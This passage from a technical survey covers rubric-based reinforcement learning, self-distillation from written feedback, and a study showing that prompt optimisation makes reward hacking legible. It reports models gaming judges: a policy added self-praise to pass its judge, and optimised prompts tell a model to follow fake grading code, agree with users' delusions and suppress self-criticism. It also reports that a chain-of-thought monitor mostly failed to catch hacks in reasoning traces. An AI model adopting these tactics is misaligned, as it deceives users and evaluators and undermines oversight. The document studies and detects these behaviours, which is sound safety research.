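| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs (starting model) | 62.7 | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs (previous step) | 63.2 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

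Pairs of answers produced more useful criteria than single answers in almost every comparison, probably because a model can spot a difference more easily than it can say what one answer lacks. The most striking gain over fixed rubrics, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to between 2.4 and 3.5 points after adjusting for answer length. The same adjustment removes the gain from the fixed rubrics, so much of what the policies learned was to write longer answers.

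A separate run on expert science questions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 36.2% with fixed rubrics and 37.6% or 38.1% with criteria from pairs, a difference of three or four questions.

### Two criteria against self-praise

A developer can also watch for new faults and write the missing criteria by hand. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdvancedIF* while training Llama 4 Maverick at Meta to follow complicated instructions. In early runs, the policy began adding remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the judge into passing the answer. The team added two criteria to every rubric. One forbids oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence.

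These criteria have an unusually large effect because an answer earns a reward of 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. An otherwise perfect answer that contains self-praise therefore earns 0.

He and colleagues report that the two criteria solved the problem and that the self-praise and overlong answers returned without them. They give examples but no counts. The trained model met every criterion on 58.1% of the AdvancedIF benchmark, up from 51.4%, but that gain also reflects a judge the team had trained on human verdicts.

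Criteria like these are easy to add, but they cover only faults that someone has already seen. The table above gives a rough idea of how much general criteria can help. Adding a standard set of them to every question lowered the score on human-written rubrics, but did about as well as one of the pairwise variants on length-adjusted AlpacaEval.

### Criteria that nobody asked for

When a model writes new criteria from another model's answers, the rubric can drift away from what people want. In DR Tulu and the pairwise method, no person reviews the new criteria before they affect training. The policy then changes to meet them, and the next criteria come from its new answers.

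Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical argument for adding criteria that also helps to show the danger. They suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria people care about, some of which are missing from the rubric. They then prove a limit on how far the training update can be from the ideal one:

error in the update ≤ *K* × (total weight of the missing criteria)

Here *K* depends on the policy but not on the rubric, so adding a missing criterion lowers the limit. But the proof assumes that people want every criterion in the rubric. If they don't, the same reasoning gives a limit of *K* × (missing weight + unwanted weight), so adding an unwanted criterion raises the limit.

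New criteria can make up almost half of a rubric's points, as one of their published examples shows. A user asks how to make a particular chemical economically from glyoxal and what the hazards are. The human-written rubric is worth 51 points, and the pairwise method added 13 criteria worth another 43. Some of the new criteria are sensible, such as naming the chemicals correctly. Others reward advice on monitoring the reactions, purifying the product and scaling up production, which the user didn't request, while another rewards being concise.

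The other variant's new criteria for this question include several unrelated ones about protecting neurons. This may be only a mistake in the figure, but a similar mix-up during training would be easy to miss because the method doesn't include a human check.

Both methods limit drift by keeping the original criteria throughout. With criteria from pairs, the score on human-written rubrics for new questions rose slightly, from 61.0 to 62.7 or 63.2. It would probably have fallen if the policy had moved far from what those rubrics reward. The policy could still have drifted in ways those rubrics don't cover, such as adding unrequested sections.

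### Testing a criterion before using it

Reading a criterion is a poor way to tell whether it will help. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had an LLM add a plausible but harmful criterion to good rubrics, then asked two models which version was better. The models compared either the rubrics themselves or answers written to satisfy them. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which they picked the better rubric.

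| Model | What it compared | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rubric texts | 72 | 40 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Answers | 84 | 91 | 73 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Rubric texts | 36 | 15 | 34 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Answers | 77 | 76 | 65 |

When Gemini compared rubrics by their text alone, it picked the better one only 15% of the time on HealthBench. A model that writes criteria during training could easily make the same mistake.

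The method builds a rubric from scratch and tests each proposed criterion on two pairs of answers. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is that the answer checks the options in at least two separate steps. For one pair, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it so that it doesn't. The edited answer is just "29", which is worse, so the criterion looks useful.

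For the other pair, the model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3." It then edits this answer to use two steps, which doesn't improve it. The method accepts a criterion only if meeting it improves the answer in both pairs, so it rejects this one.

Comparing answers this way avoids training a separate policy for each rubric. Yang, Pan and colleagues prove that the comparison would, on average, rank rubrics in the same order as training would, if each trained policy met every criterion in its rubric and otherwise stayed as close as possible to the original policy. Real policies rarely meet every criterion, so the proof is only a rough justification.

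*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that looks for missing criteria before training starts. One model writes a bad answer meant to get full marks under the rubric, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says Paris is in Asia. If the answer passes every criterion and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious fault, another model repairs the rubric. The repair is kept only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewing model approves the change. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

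Rubrics written straight from the question gave the higher score to the answer known to be better in 70.1% of pairs. Repairing the rubrics raised this to 77.1%, but only to 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults without writing an answer. Written criticism of the rubric was therefore much less useful than a concrete bad answer whose fault another model had confirmed.

The team then used the rubrics to train three small policies. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. Its advantage over unrepaired rubrics on length-adjusted AlpacaEval was 6.2 points for the weakest policy, 3.4 for the next and 0.7 for the strongest. The rubrics stay fixed during training, so this method helps only if the simulated attacks resemble those the policy later learns.

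In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep writing criteria during training but tie them to human preferences. Their judge compares each answer with another drawn at random from the same group. It lists the differences, writes weighted criteria for them and scores the answer on each criterion from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). If one answer to the parent gives a much better dose than the other (weight 3) but is slightly less clear (weight 1), its score is (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) ÷ 4, or 1.25.

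A fixed set of guidelines, called a meta-rubric, tells the judge what kinds of criteria to write and which faults are unacceptable. To improve the general guidelines, Jia and colleagues tried many edits and kept those that made the judge agree more often with people on about 2,000 labelled pairs of answers. Separate programs check requirements such as word counts. The team reports consistent gains over training with an ordinary reward model. The human labels give the changing criteria a common standard, but a judge that agrees with people on those pairs may still write a poor criterion for a new one.

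### Who graded the trained models

The reported results for DR Tulu, the pairwise method, AdvancedIF and RubricArmor come from LLM judges or automatic checks, not from people grading the trained models' answers. For the pairwise method, people graded answers to 500 prompts from each of the two datasets, but the team used those grades only to choose the training judge.

DR Tulu's benchmark judges weren't given the training criteria, but most used their own rubrics. The ResearchQA judge was also the same model that supplied the reward, GPT-4.1-mini. A better check is a set of short factual questions with known answers. Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average on these from 58.0 to 61.3, even though that stage used only questions that need long answers. The team didn't run this test on a model trained with fixed rubrics, so the result doesn't show whether changing the criteria helped.

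The pairwise method has the most direct evidence from judges without a rubric. Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 62.2% of the time when training used fixed rubrics, and about 68% when it used the added criteria. Even the fixed-rubric result differs sharply from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, in which judges without a rubric mostly preferred the untrained model. The two experiments used different questions and different judge instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions stressed factual correctness, while Gemini's listed depth and level of detail among the qualities to reward, though Gemini was also told to ignore length.

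## Training the weights on the written feedback itself

Rewriting a rubric during training changes what the judge rewards, but the policy still receives only a number. Several methods from 2026 use the feedback text itself in the training update. They can pinpoint the words that caused a fault, and on some tasks they beat GRPO by a wide margin. But the best-known result does not generalize to new problems, and irrelevant feedback sometimes trains a model almost as well as relevant feedback.

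### Rereading an answer with the feedback in view

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Each update has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It receives written feedback, such as an error message.
3. With the feedback in its context, the model goes through its original answer and calculates how probable each token, and each likely alternative, now is. It doesn't write a new answer.
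4. Training moves the probabilities the model assigns without the feedback towards those it assigned with it.

The model with the feedback in its context is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. (In practice, the teacher's weights change more slowly than the student's, which keeps training stable.) The loss, which training tries to reduce, adds up how far apart they are at each position in the answer:

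loss = sum over positions of KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = sum over possible next tokens of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Each update changes only the student's side. Hübotter and colleagues show that this amounts to replacing GRPO's advantage with a different one for every token:

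GRPO: advantage of every token = answer's score − group's average score

SDPO: advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

In the paper's example, a user asks Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the code should now be `range(1, n)`. With the feedback in context, most of the model's probabilities hardly change, and the changes are concentrated on the part of the range that needs correcting.

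Suppose the probability of the plus sign falls from 0.90 to 0.30, and the probability of a closing bracket in its place rises from 0.05 to 0.60. The plus sign then has an advantage of log(0.30 ÷ 0.90), or −1.10, and the bracket has an advantage of log(0.60 ÷ 0.05), or +2.48. GRPO would give the bracket no advantage, because the model didn't write it.

A judge's remark that an answer "gives no dose" could in principle work the same way, by making the model more likely to give a dose after the word "paracetamol". Hübotter and colleagues left open-ended tasks like this one for future work.

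### Problems seen in training and new ones

On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. The feedback came from running the code, not from an LLM judge. A typical message gave the type of error, the line where it occurred and the input that caused it. When another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the teacher also received that solution.

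Both kinds of feedback helped. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with program output alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone and 48.3% with both. SDPO still beat GRPO when its advantages were averaged into one number per answer, so the feedback was useful even when it wasn't used to pinpoint the faulty tokens, though pinpointing them added a further gain.

However, the model trained on the same 131 problems it was tested on, and only half of each problem's test cases were new. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, instead trained models on half of the problems and tested them on the other half. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 steps.

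| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO had taught the models to solve particular problems, not to program better. It also left them with fewer distinct solutions per problem than GRPO did. Even on the training problems, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps for the two Qwen models. Hübotter and colleagues had compared the methods at around step 80.

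Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would most improve scores on new problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. For Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO, so a small SDPO step would be expected to lower the score. For the other two models, SDPO's similarity was close to zero.

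Overfitting to one problem does no harm if that problem is the only one that matters. Hübotter and colleagues ran SDPO separately on each of nine very hard programming problems, and it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. Repeated sampling succeeded in 41.5%, and keeping the feedback in a long conversation without changing the weights succeeded in 35.6%.

SDPO can also learn when the only outside feedback is a score. It then shows the teacher a successful attempt at the same question. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. These are the best accuracies that each method reached in five hours of training:

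| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

GRPO did better than SDPO in biology with both models and in tool use with Olmo. Chemistry accounts for nearly all of SDPO's lead. Without chemistry, SDPO averages 67.4% and GRPO 67.1%.

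When Adhinarta and colleagues repeated these experiments with Qwen3-8B, the two methods again scored about the same overall, with 66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO. But training on one science subject with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other four tasks by 7 to 17 points, while training with GRPO raised it by about one point.

SDPO's answers were also, on average, less than a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues count this as a benefit because GRPO's answers were full of "Hmm" and "Wait" and sometimes went in circles. But Adhinarta and colleagues cite later studies in which self-distillation removed such words and made models worse at correcting their own mistakes.

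### A solution or a critique

A related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), shows the teacher a reference solution. To find out whether the solution matters, Adhinarta and colleagues replaced it with the solution to a different mathematics problem, or left it out. The teacher used Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, in which the model thinks at length before answering, and the student did not. The student's accuracy on competition problems was:

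| What the teacher saw | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 19.3 |
| The right solution | 33.1 |
| The solution to a different problem | 33.2 |
| No solution | 44.6 |

When the teacher didn't use the reasoning mode either, accuracy stayed near 20% in all three cases. The student had therefore learned to reason at length from the teacher, and the reference solutions had contributed nothing.

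Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. Finding an error requires comparing the attempt with the solution, and a teacher that only assigns probabilities never does this. They therefore had a critic model first compare the two, quote each wrong sentence and explain why it was wrong. This critique replaced the solution in the teacher's context.

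They then measured how the teacher's probabilities changed just after the first error, relative to error-free passages in the same attempt. The unit is the standard deviation across those passages. A useful teacher should react more strongly at the error (a positive number in the first column) and make the student's wrong words less likely (a negative number in the second). These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles:

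| What the teacher saw | Strength of reaction | Probability of the wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 | −0.07 |

The change in the second column was −0.47 with only the reasons from GPT-5.2's critiques and −0.16 with only the quotations. The quotation mainly helps the teacher locate the error, while the reason contributes most to correcting it. This is unusually direct evidence that written reasons can add something to training that a score or a pointer to the mistake does not.

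The critiques also made words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely after errors, which is the opposite of the problem other studies had found with self-distillation.

But good critiques are hard to get. Even with the reference solution, GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence close to a known error in only 57 to 67% of wrong attempts, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in about 20%. Maniparambil and colleagues have trained models this way only on a small scale. In a run of 100 steps on 320 puzzles, adding critique-based self-distillation improved accuracy on unfamiliar problems more than GRPO alone or self-distillation from reference solutions.

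### Learning from a judge's critiques

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* tests judges' critiques on more tasks. Qwen3-235B criticises each answer from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which then tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts mainly teaches the smaller model to use critiques, which it won't have when users ask it questions. The paper proposes two ways to improve the first attempt.

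The first, also called self-distillation, works on whole answers. It trains the model to give its second answer in response to the original question, without the critique. Each second answer has an advantage:

advantage = second answer's score − average score of the first answers

If one of four first answers was correct, their average score is 0.25. A correct second answer then has an advantage of +0.75, and an incorrect one has −0.25. Subtracting the average of the second answers instead would make every advantage zero when all four were correct, so the best critiques would add nothing to training.

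The second method, feedback modelling, combines ordinary reinforcement learning with training the model to predict the text of the critique. The model can then criticise and revise its own answers when no judge is available. Revising its answers this way improved them further on logic puzzles and mathematics, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

The table shows first-attempt results. The puzzle and mathematics scores are percentages. LLM judges gave the writing scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

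| Task | No training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Stories (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Varied writing (WritingBench) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on the puzzles and modest in mathematics. The content of the critiques mattered on both kinds of task, since a bare "correct" or "incorrect" worked less well. But a model almost 30 times the size of the policy wrote the critiques, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge, which was not available in GRPO training.

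The story results show that training the weights isn't always necessary. Feedback Descent, which revises text without changing the weights, scored 8.25 on LitBench, well above GRPO. On the logic puzzles, however, it did no better than the untrained model.

### Giving the teacher the rubric

A developer can also use a rubric for self-distillation without having a judge grade any answers. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei and colleagues put the question's rubric in the context of a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, and train the student towards the teacher's predictions. For the parent's question, the rubric would include the criterion about a dose, so the teacher would give a dose a higher probability wherever the student mentions paracetamol. The rubric describes what a good answer should contain, but the teacher gets no verdicts or justifications about the student's answer.

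Across four small models, self-distillation raised rubric scores by an average of 6.1 points on medical tests and 4.9 on science tests. GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. Most configurations had only one training run, so the two methods are best read as tied. GRPO needed about a million calls to the judge for the medical training, while self-distillation needed none.

The two methods differed more in the answers they produced. After medical training with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B made 38.4 factual claims per answer, up from 15.8, and the share that were false rose from 30.5% to 45.1%. With self-distillation, it made 25.8 claims per answer, of which 35.1% were false. An LLM did the fact-checking, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, they suggest that a model can learn from a rubric with much less padding and error than GRPO produced with this judge.

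A better judge can reverse the result. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GRPO scored about the same in medicine (36.7 versus 36.8) and higher in science (39.2 versus 35.9).

In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B. They first trained a model to write rubrics, then gave those rubrics to the teacher. The policy's average over six benchmarks rose from 65.9 to 70.6, compared with 69.6 for GRPO with rubric scores and 69.7 for self-distillation from reference answers.

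Short explanations may work better than rubrics when the model being trained is itself a judge. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), a small judge averaged 77.7% accuracy after training on explanations of why one answer was preferable, and 75.6% after training on generated rubrics, which were much longer.

### Rewards from the judge's own gradients

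Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, get token-level rewards without any written feedback. Their judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, answers only "true" or "false" for each criterion. The method then calculates how much each token of the answer contributed to a "true" verdict:

contribution of a token = gradient · embedding

The embedding is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the judge. The gradient shows how the log-probability of the verdict would change with small changes to those numbers. It is a gradient in the mathematical sense, unlike the textual gradients used to rewrite prompts. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the token's contribution. A softmax then turns the contributions into shares that add up to 1, and each token gets its share of the criterion's points.

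In the parent's rubric, naming the warning signs is worth 3 of the 6 points, a reward of 0.5. If the sentence listing them gets 80% of that reward, its tokens split 0.4 and the tokens in the rest of the answer split 0.1. Training credits each token with its own reward plus all later rewards. A sentence about paracetamol therefore gets much of the credit for the warning signs if it comes before them, but little if it comes after.

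The method can penalise a recommendation of aspirin in the same way, because the judge marks that criterion "true" and its points are negative. A missing dose is harder to handle because its criterion is "false" and so contributes no token rewards, and no token shows where the dose should have been. A written remark can supply that information.

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on four sets of medical and science questions and graded the answers with two other models. Grad2Reward beat ordinary GRPO in all 24 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, it scored 44.5 on HealthBench, compared with 39.5 for GRPO and 32.2 before training. Another method, RuscaRL, which shows the policy parts of the rubric during training, scored highest in four of the 24.

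Token-level rewards don't always help. When the team used only the size of each gradient, not its direction, the HealthBench score was at most 38.7, slightly below GRPO. All 24 comparisons use rubrics, so they don't show whether the answers improved in other ways. The policy scored 26.1% on the fixed-answer questions of GPQA-Diamond, about the level of guessing.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the judge's verdicts without working at the level of single tokens. It groups similar criteria from different questions into capabilities, such as using evidence, and tracks which ones the policy is weak in. During training, the policy gets extra guidance on its weakest capability, and answers that do well on that capability get extra credit. The paper reports gains of up to 7.6 points over reinforcement learning without this structure.

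### When the feedback is wrong

Hübotter and colleagues warn that SDPO may fail if the feedback is misleading. To see how much the quality of a rubric matters, Gu and colleagues trained with deliberately bad ones:

| Rubric in the teacher's context | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 65.9 |
| The same general rubric for every question | 69.9 |
| Half the right rubric, half another question's | 69.9 |
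| Another question's rubric | 70.0 |
| Half the right rubric | 70.2 |
| The full rubric | 70.6 |

A rubric written for a different question still produced 87% of the gain. Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher makes up for bad criteria by using the reference answer, but in their formula the teacher is given only the question and the rubric. A simpler explanation is that any list of criteria makes the teacher answer more carefully, and the student learns to do the same. This may also be true of prompt optimisation, where Melcer and colleagues found that wrong answer keys did no significant harm.

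*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) bases the claim in its title on experiments with text and images. The finding is encouraging for developers whose feedback contains errors, but it also means that a higher score after self-distillation doesn't show that the model learned what the feedback said.

A model can easily ignore a rubric for another question, but a false remark about its own answer could do more damage, because SDPO's loss doesn't check whether the resulting change is an improvement. The self-distillation method that trains on second answers has some protection, because it also scores them. If a false remark led to a worse second answer, that answer would get a low score and training would make it less likely. This protection fails if the judge that wrote the remark also supplies the score and repeats its mistake.

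Combining SDPO with an ordinary reward is another option:

combined advantage = λ × GRPO's advantage + (1 − λ) × SDPO's advantage

With λ = 0.9, the mixture worked much better than SDPO alone for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that is bad at using feedback, but slightly worse for Qwen3-8B. Hübotter and colleagues compared them on the programming problems used for training, so the results don't show which mixture would work best on new problems.

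## What optimised prompts reveal about reward hacking

If prompt optimisation finds a way to cheat the reward, the cheat should appear in the prompt as a readable instruction. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested this by using the same flawed rewards for GEPA and reinforcement learning. Prompts that caused frequent hacking usually described the hack, while the reasoning of the models trained with reinforcement learning described it less often. But Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning about them, so the comparison favours the prompts.

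### Three rewards with a known flaw

The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B did the tasks in all the experiments. Reinforcement learning trained a small set of weights added to the model. For GEPA, the reflecting model was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, and it read ten attempts at a time with their scores but no written reasons for the scores.

The first setting uses multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, half of them with a hint that points to a wrong answer. One kind of hint is fake grading code. For example, the code attached to a question about the father of Zeus accepts only "D", although the right answer is C, Cronus.

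In the second setting, fictional users describe odd beliefs, for example that someone has planted a device in their body to listen to their thoughts. Notes on past conversations show whether each user follows AI advice blindly or checks it with other people.

In the third setting, the model must write a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair appears in a set phrase, as in rock → roll → dice ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"). It must then list reasons why each link might be invalid. An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, reads the whole reply, so honest self-criticism can lower the model's score.

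| Setting | Proxy reward | True reward | What counts as hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints | 1 for the hinted answer, or for the correct answer if there is no hint | 1 for the correct answer | Giving the hinted answer |
| Flattery | Agreement with trusting users; five criteria for sceptical ones | The five criteria for everyone | Agreeing with a trusting user (at least 6 out of 10) |
| Word chains | Judge's score for the whole reply | Average of the judge's score without the commentary and a point for real self-criticism | No real self-criticism |

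The five criteria are giving a realistic explanation, suggesting talking to a person, saying that there is no evidence, showing empathy and including relevant facts. Biddulph and Carroll describe them as a stand-in and say that maximising them would be undesirable in practice. The "true" reward is therefore also a proxy, but it lacks the flaw they built into the other reward.

They published the highest-scoring prompt for each setting, and for each of the six kinds of hint:

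| Setting | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints (six prompts) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Flattery | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These prompts give blunt instructions. The flattery prompt divides users into believers and sceptics, and forbids the model to cast doubt on a believer's idea. The word-chain prompt tells the model to call every link valid and never express doubt about its own answer. The model's praise for its word chains also raised the judge's score from about 0.40 to 0.63. The lower figure is the score for the chains alone, as implied by a true reward of 0.24 and a hacking rate of 92%.

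### How often the hack is in writing

Biddulph and Carroll used GPT-5 as a monitor to check whether either the optimised prompt or the trained model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) stated the hack. The monitor's recall is the share of hacking answers for which it found such a statement.

The gap in recall between prompts and reasoning was widest for word chains. Among models that often hacked, recall was 0.93 for prompts from runs in which the reflecting model was told to look for hacks, and 0.01 for the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. On flattery, the reasoning of the models that hacked most had a recall of 0.45, and the prompts had higher recall. The gap was smallest for hints, because Qwen tends to mention hints in its reasoning whether or not it follows them.

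Two people checked samples of the monitor's decisions. Each figure in the table is the number of texts, out of 15, that state the hack. Half of each sample came from models that hacked less than 60% of the time, so the figures for prompts are lower than they would be if the samples included only models that hacked more often.

| Setting | Prompts, monitor | Prompts, two people | Reasoning, monitor | Reasoning, two people |
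|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints | 15 | 15 and 15 | 13 | 12 and 11 |
| Flattery | 8 | 11 and 11 | 2 | 1 and 4 |
| Word chains | 9 | 8 and 7 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The results for reasoning traces depend more on the choice of monitor than the results for prompts do. When Claude Opus 5 re-judged 500 prompts and 500 reasoning traces, it disagreed with GPT-5, the original monitor, on 4% of the prompts and 18% of the traces. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that with Claude as the monitor, the recall of 0.45 on flattery would rise to about 0.75. On word chains, Claude found the hack in 35 of 181 traces where GPT-5 had not, so the figure of 0.01 is probably too low. Claude also found the hack in more of the word-chain prompts than GPT-5 did, so the gap between prompts and traces remains wide.

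The definition of a stated hack also makes prompts more likely to qualify than reasoning. For word chains, the text has to express a general policy, such as calling every link valid. Prompts consist of general policies, but a model reasoning about one chain can call its links valid without stating a policy.

Depending on the setting, 78% to 87% of flagged prompts produced a hacking rate of at least 40%. Most of the exceptions with hints involved one type of hint, in which the model sees its own earlier answer and the user tells it not to stick to that answer. The prompt told Qwen to repeat the answer anyway, but it didn't do so reliably.

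### Deleting the hack

Since the hack is an instruction in the prompt, a developer can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the hack in each setting and had it remove the hack. One flattery prompt had separate rules for trusting and sceptical users. The edited version kept only the rules for sceptics and applied them to everyone, so the model would kindly tell all users that there is no evidence for such beliefs.

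An earlier post by Biddulph, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, reports that deletion generally reduced hacking and raised the true reward. The proxy reward falls more or less by design, since each misleading hint the model stops following lowers it by a point. The paper gives exact averages for word chains. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because the true reward is the average of chain quality and self-criticism.

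| Prompt | Hacking rate | True reward | Implied quality of the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 47% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| After deletion, with the hack described | 25% | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| After deletion, with a general definition of hacking | 43% | 0.41 | 0.26 |

The chains stayed about as good, and the gain came from more honest self-criticism. But this worked only when Gemini was given a specific definition of what to look for. Given a general definition of exploiting flaws in the grading, it left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". Telling it that every user message asks for a critique would have made the problem clearer. For hints and flattery, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

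One of the published word-chain prompts contains a second exploit that remained after the deletion. It recommends joining words through "the" or "to", as in AIRCRAFT → THE → COMPLETION. The task defines a set phrase as one whose meaning can't be fully worked out from its words, so neither "the aircraft" nor "the completion" qualifies. Gemini's description of the hack covered only self-criticism, so it missed this exploit. The true reward wouldn't expose it either, because the same lenient judge scores the chains. A person can easily spot the exploit by reading the prompt, which is a good reason to include human review.

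Deletion can also leave behind wording that still influences the model. One edited prompt still described the model as a "logic engine" that interacts with a grading script, and Qwen copied the script's answer more often as a result. Another still recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led Qwen to support users' delusions with pseudoscience.

### Cheaper runs and a trained teacher

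GEPA needed far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll limited each GEPA run to 1,000 graded attempts. Reinforcement learning used 20,480 attempts for hints (eight answers to each of 2,560 questions), 40,000 for word chains and 160,000 for flattery, or about 20 to 160 times GEPA's limit. These figures exclude GEPA's calls to the reflecting model.

Prompt optimisation is cheaper than reinforcement learning, but in two of the three settings no prompt earned as much proxy reward. A developer who uses it to look for flaws in a reward before training could therefore miss some, because the prompts can only describe hacks that the optimiser found.

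Biddulph and Carroll tried to close the gap in stages. They first told the reflecting model to look for hacks, since it had seemed reluctant to suggest any. Next, they added a teacher, a copy of Qwen already trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. The reflecting model saw the teacher's answer and score beside each of Qwen's attempts, and tried to write instructions that would reproduce the teacher's behaviour. Finally, they also showed it the teacher's reasoning. The table shows how much each stage changed the final proxy reward. An asterisk marks changes that remained significant after correction for nine tests.

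| Addition | Hints | Flattery | Word chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to look for hacks | +0.060* | +0.045 | +0.059 |
| Teacher's answers and scores | −0.015 | +0.044 | +0.177* |
| Teacher's reasoning | +0.005 | +0.036 | −0.112 |

The teacher helped most with word chains, and its answers alone were enough. The best word-chain prompt came from a run with a teacher. It explicitly forbids self-doubt, a policy that the trained models almost never stated in their own reasoning. GEPA can therefore put into words some of what a model has learned from reinforcement learning. With a teacher, however, GEPA no longer saves computation, because the teacher has to be trained first. A prompt that gets less reward than its teacher may also leave out part of what the teacher learned. A commenter on Biddulph's post suggested looking for the missing part by comparing the internal activity of the teacher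 and the prompted model.

### Shortening the prompts

Optimised prompts often contain instructions that have no effect on the reward, which makes it harder to see which ones matter. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini divide a prompt into removable pieces and then, in each of 20 rounds, propose five combinations of pieces to cut. They tested every shortened prompt and kept those that no other version beat on both length and reward.

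One prompt for the fake grading code shrank from 742 characters to 208, while its proxy reward fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. The shortened prompt contained only an instruction to follow the code regardless of the facts and a rule about format. In every setting, prompts could lose more than half their length without becoming less likely to state the hack, while keeping at least 95% of the reward. Very short versions sometimes omitted the hack. In the hints setting, every version that kept at least 34% of the original length still stated it, and in the word chains setting the threshold was 44%.

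### Hacks that need reasoning, and hacks nobody asked for

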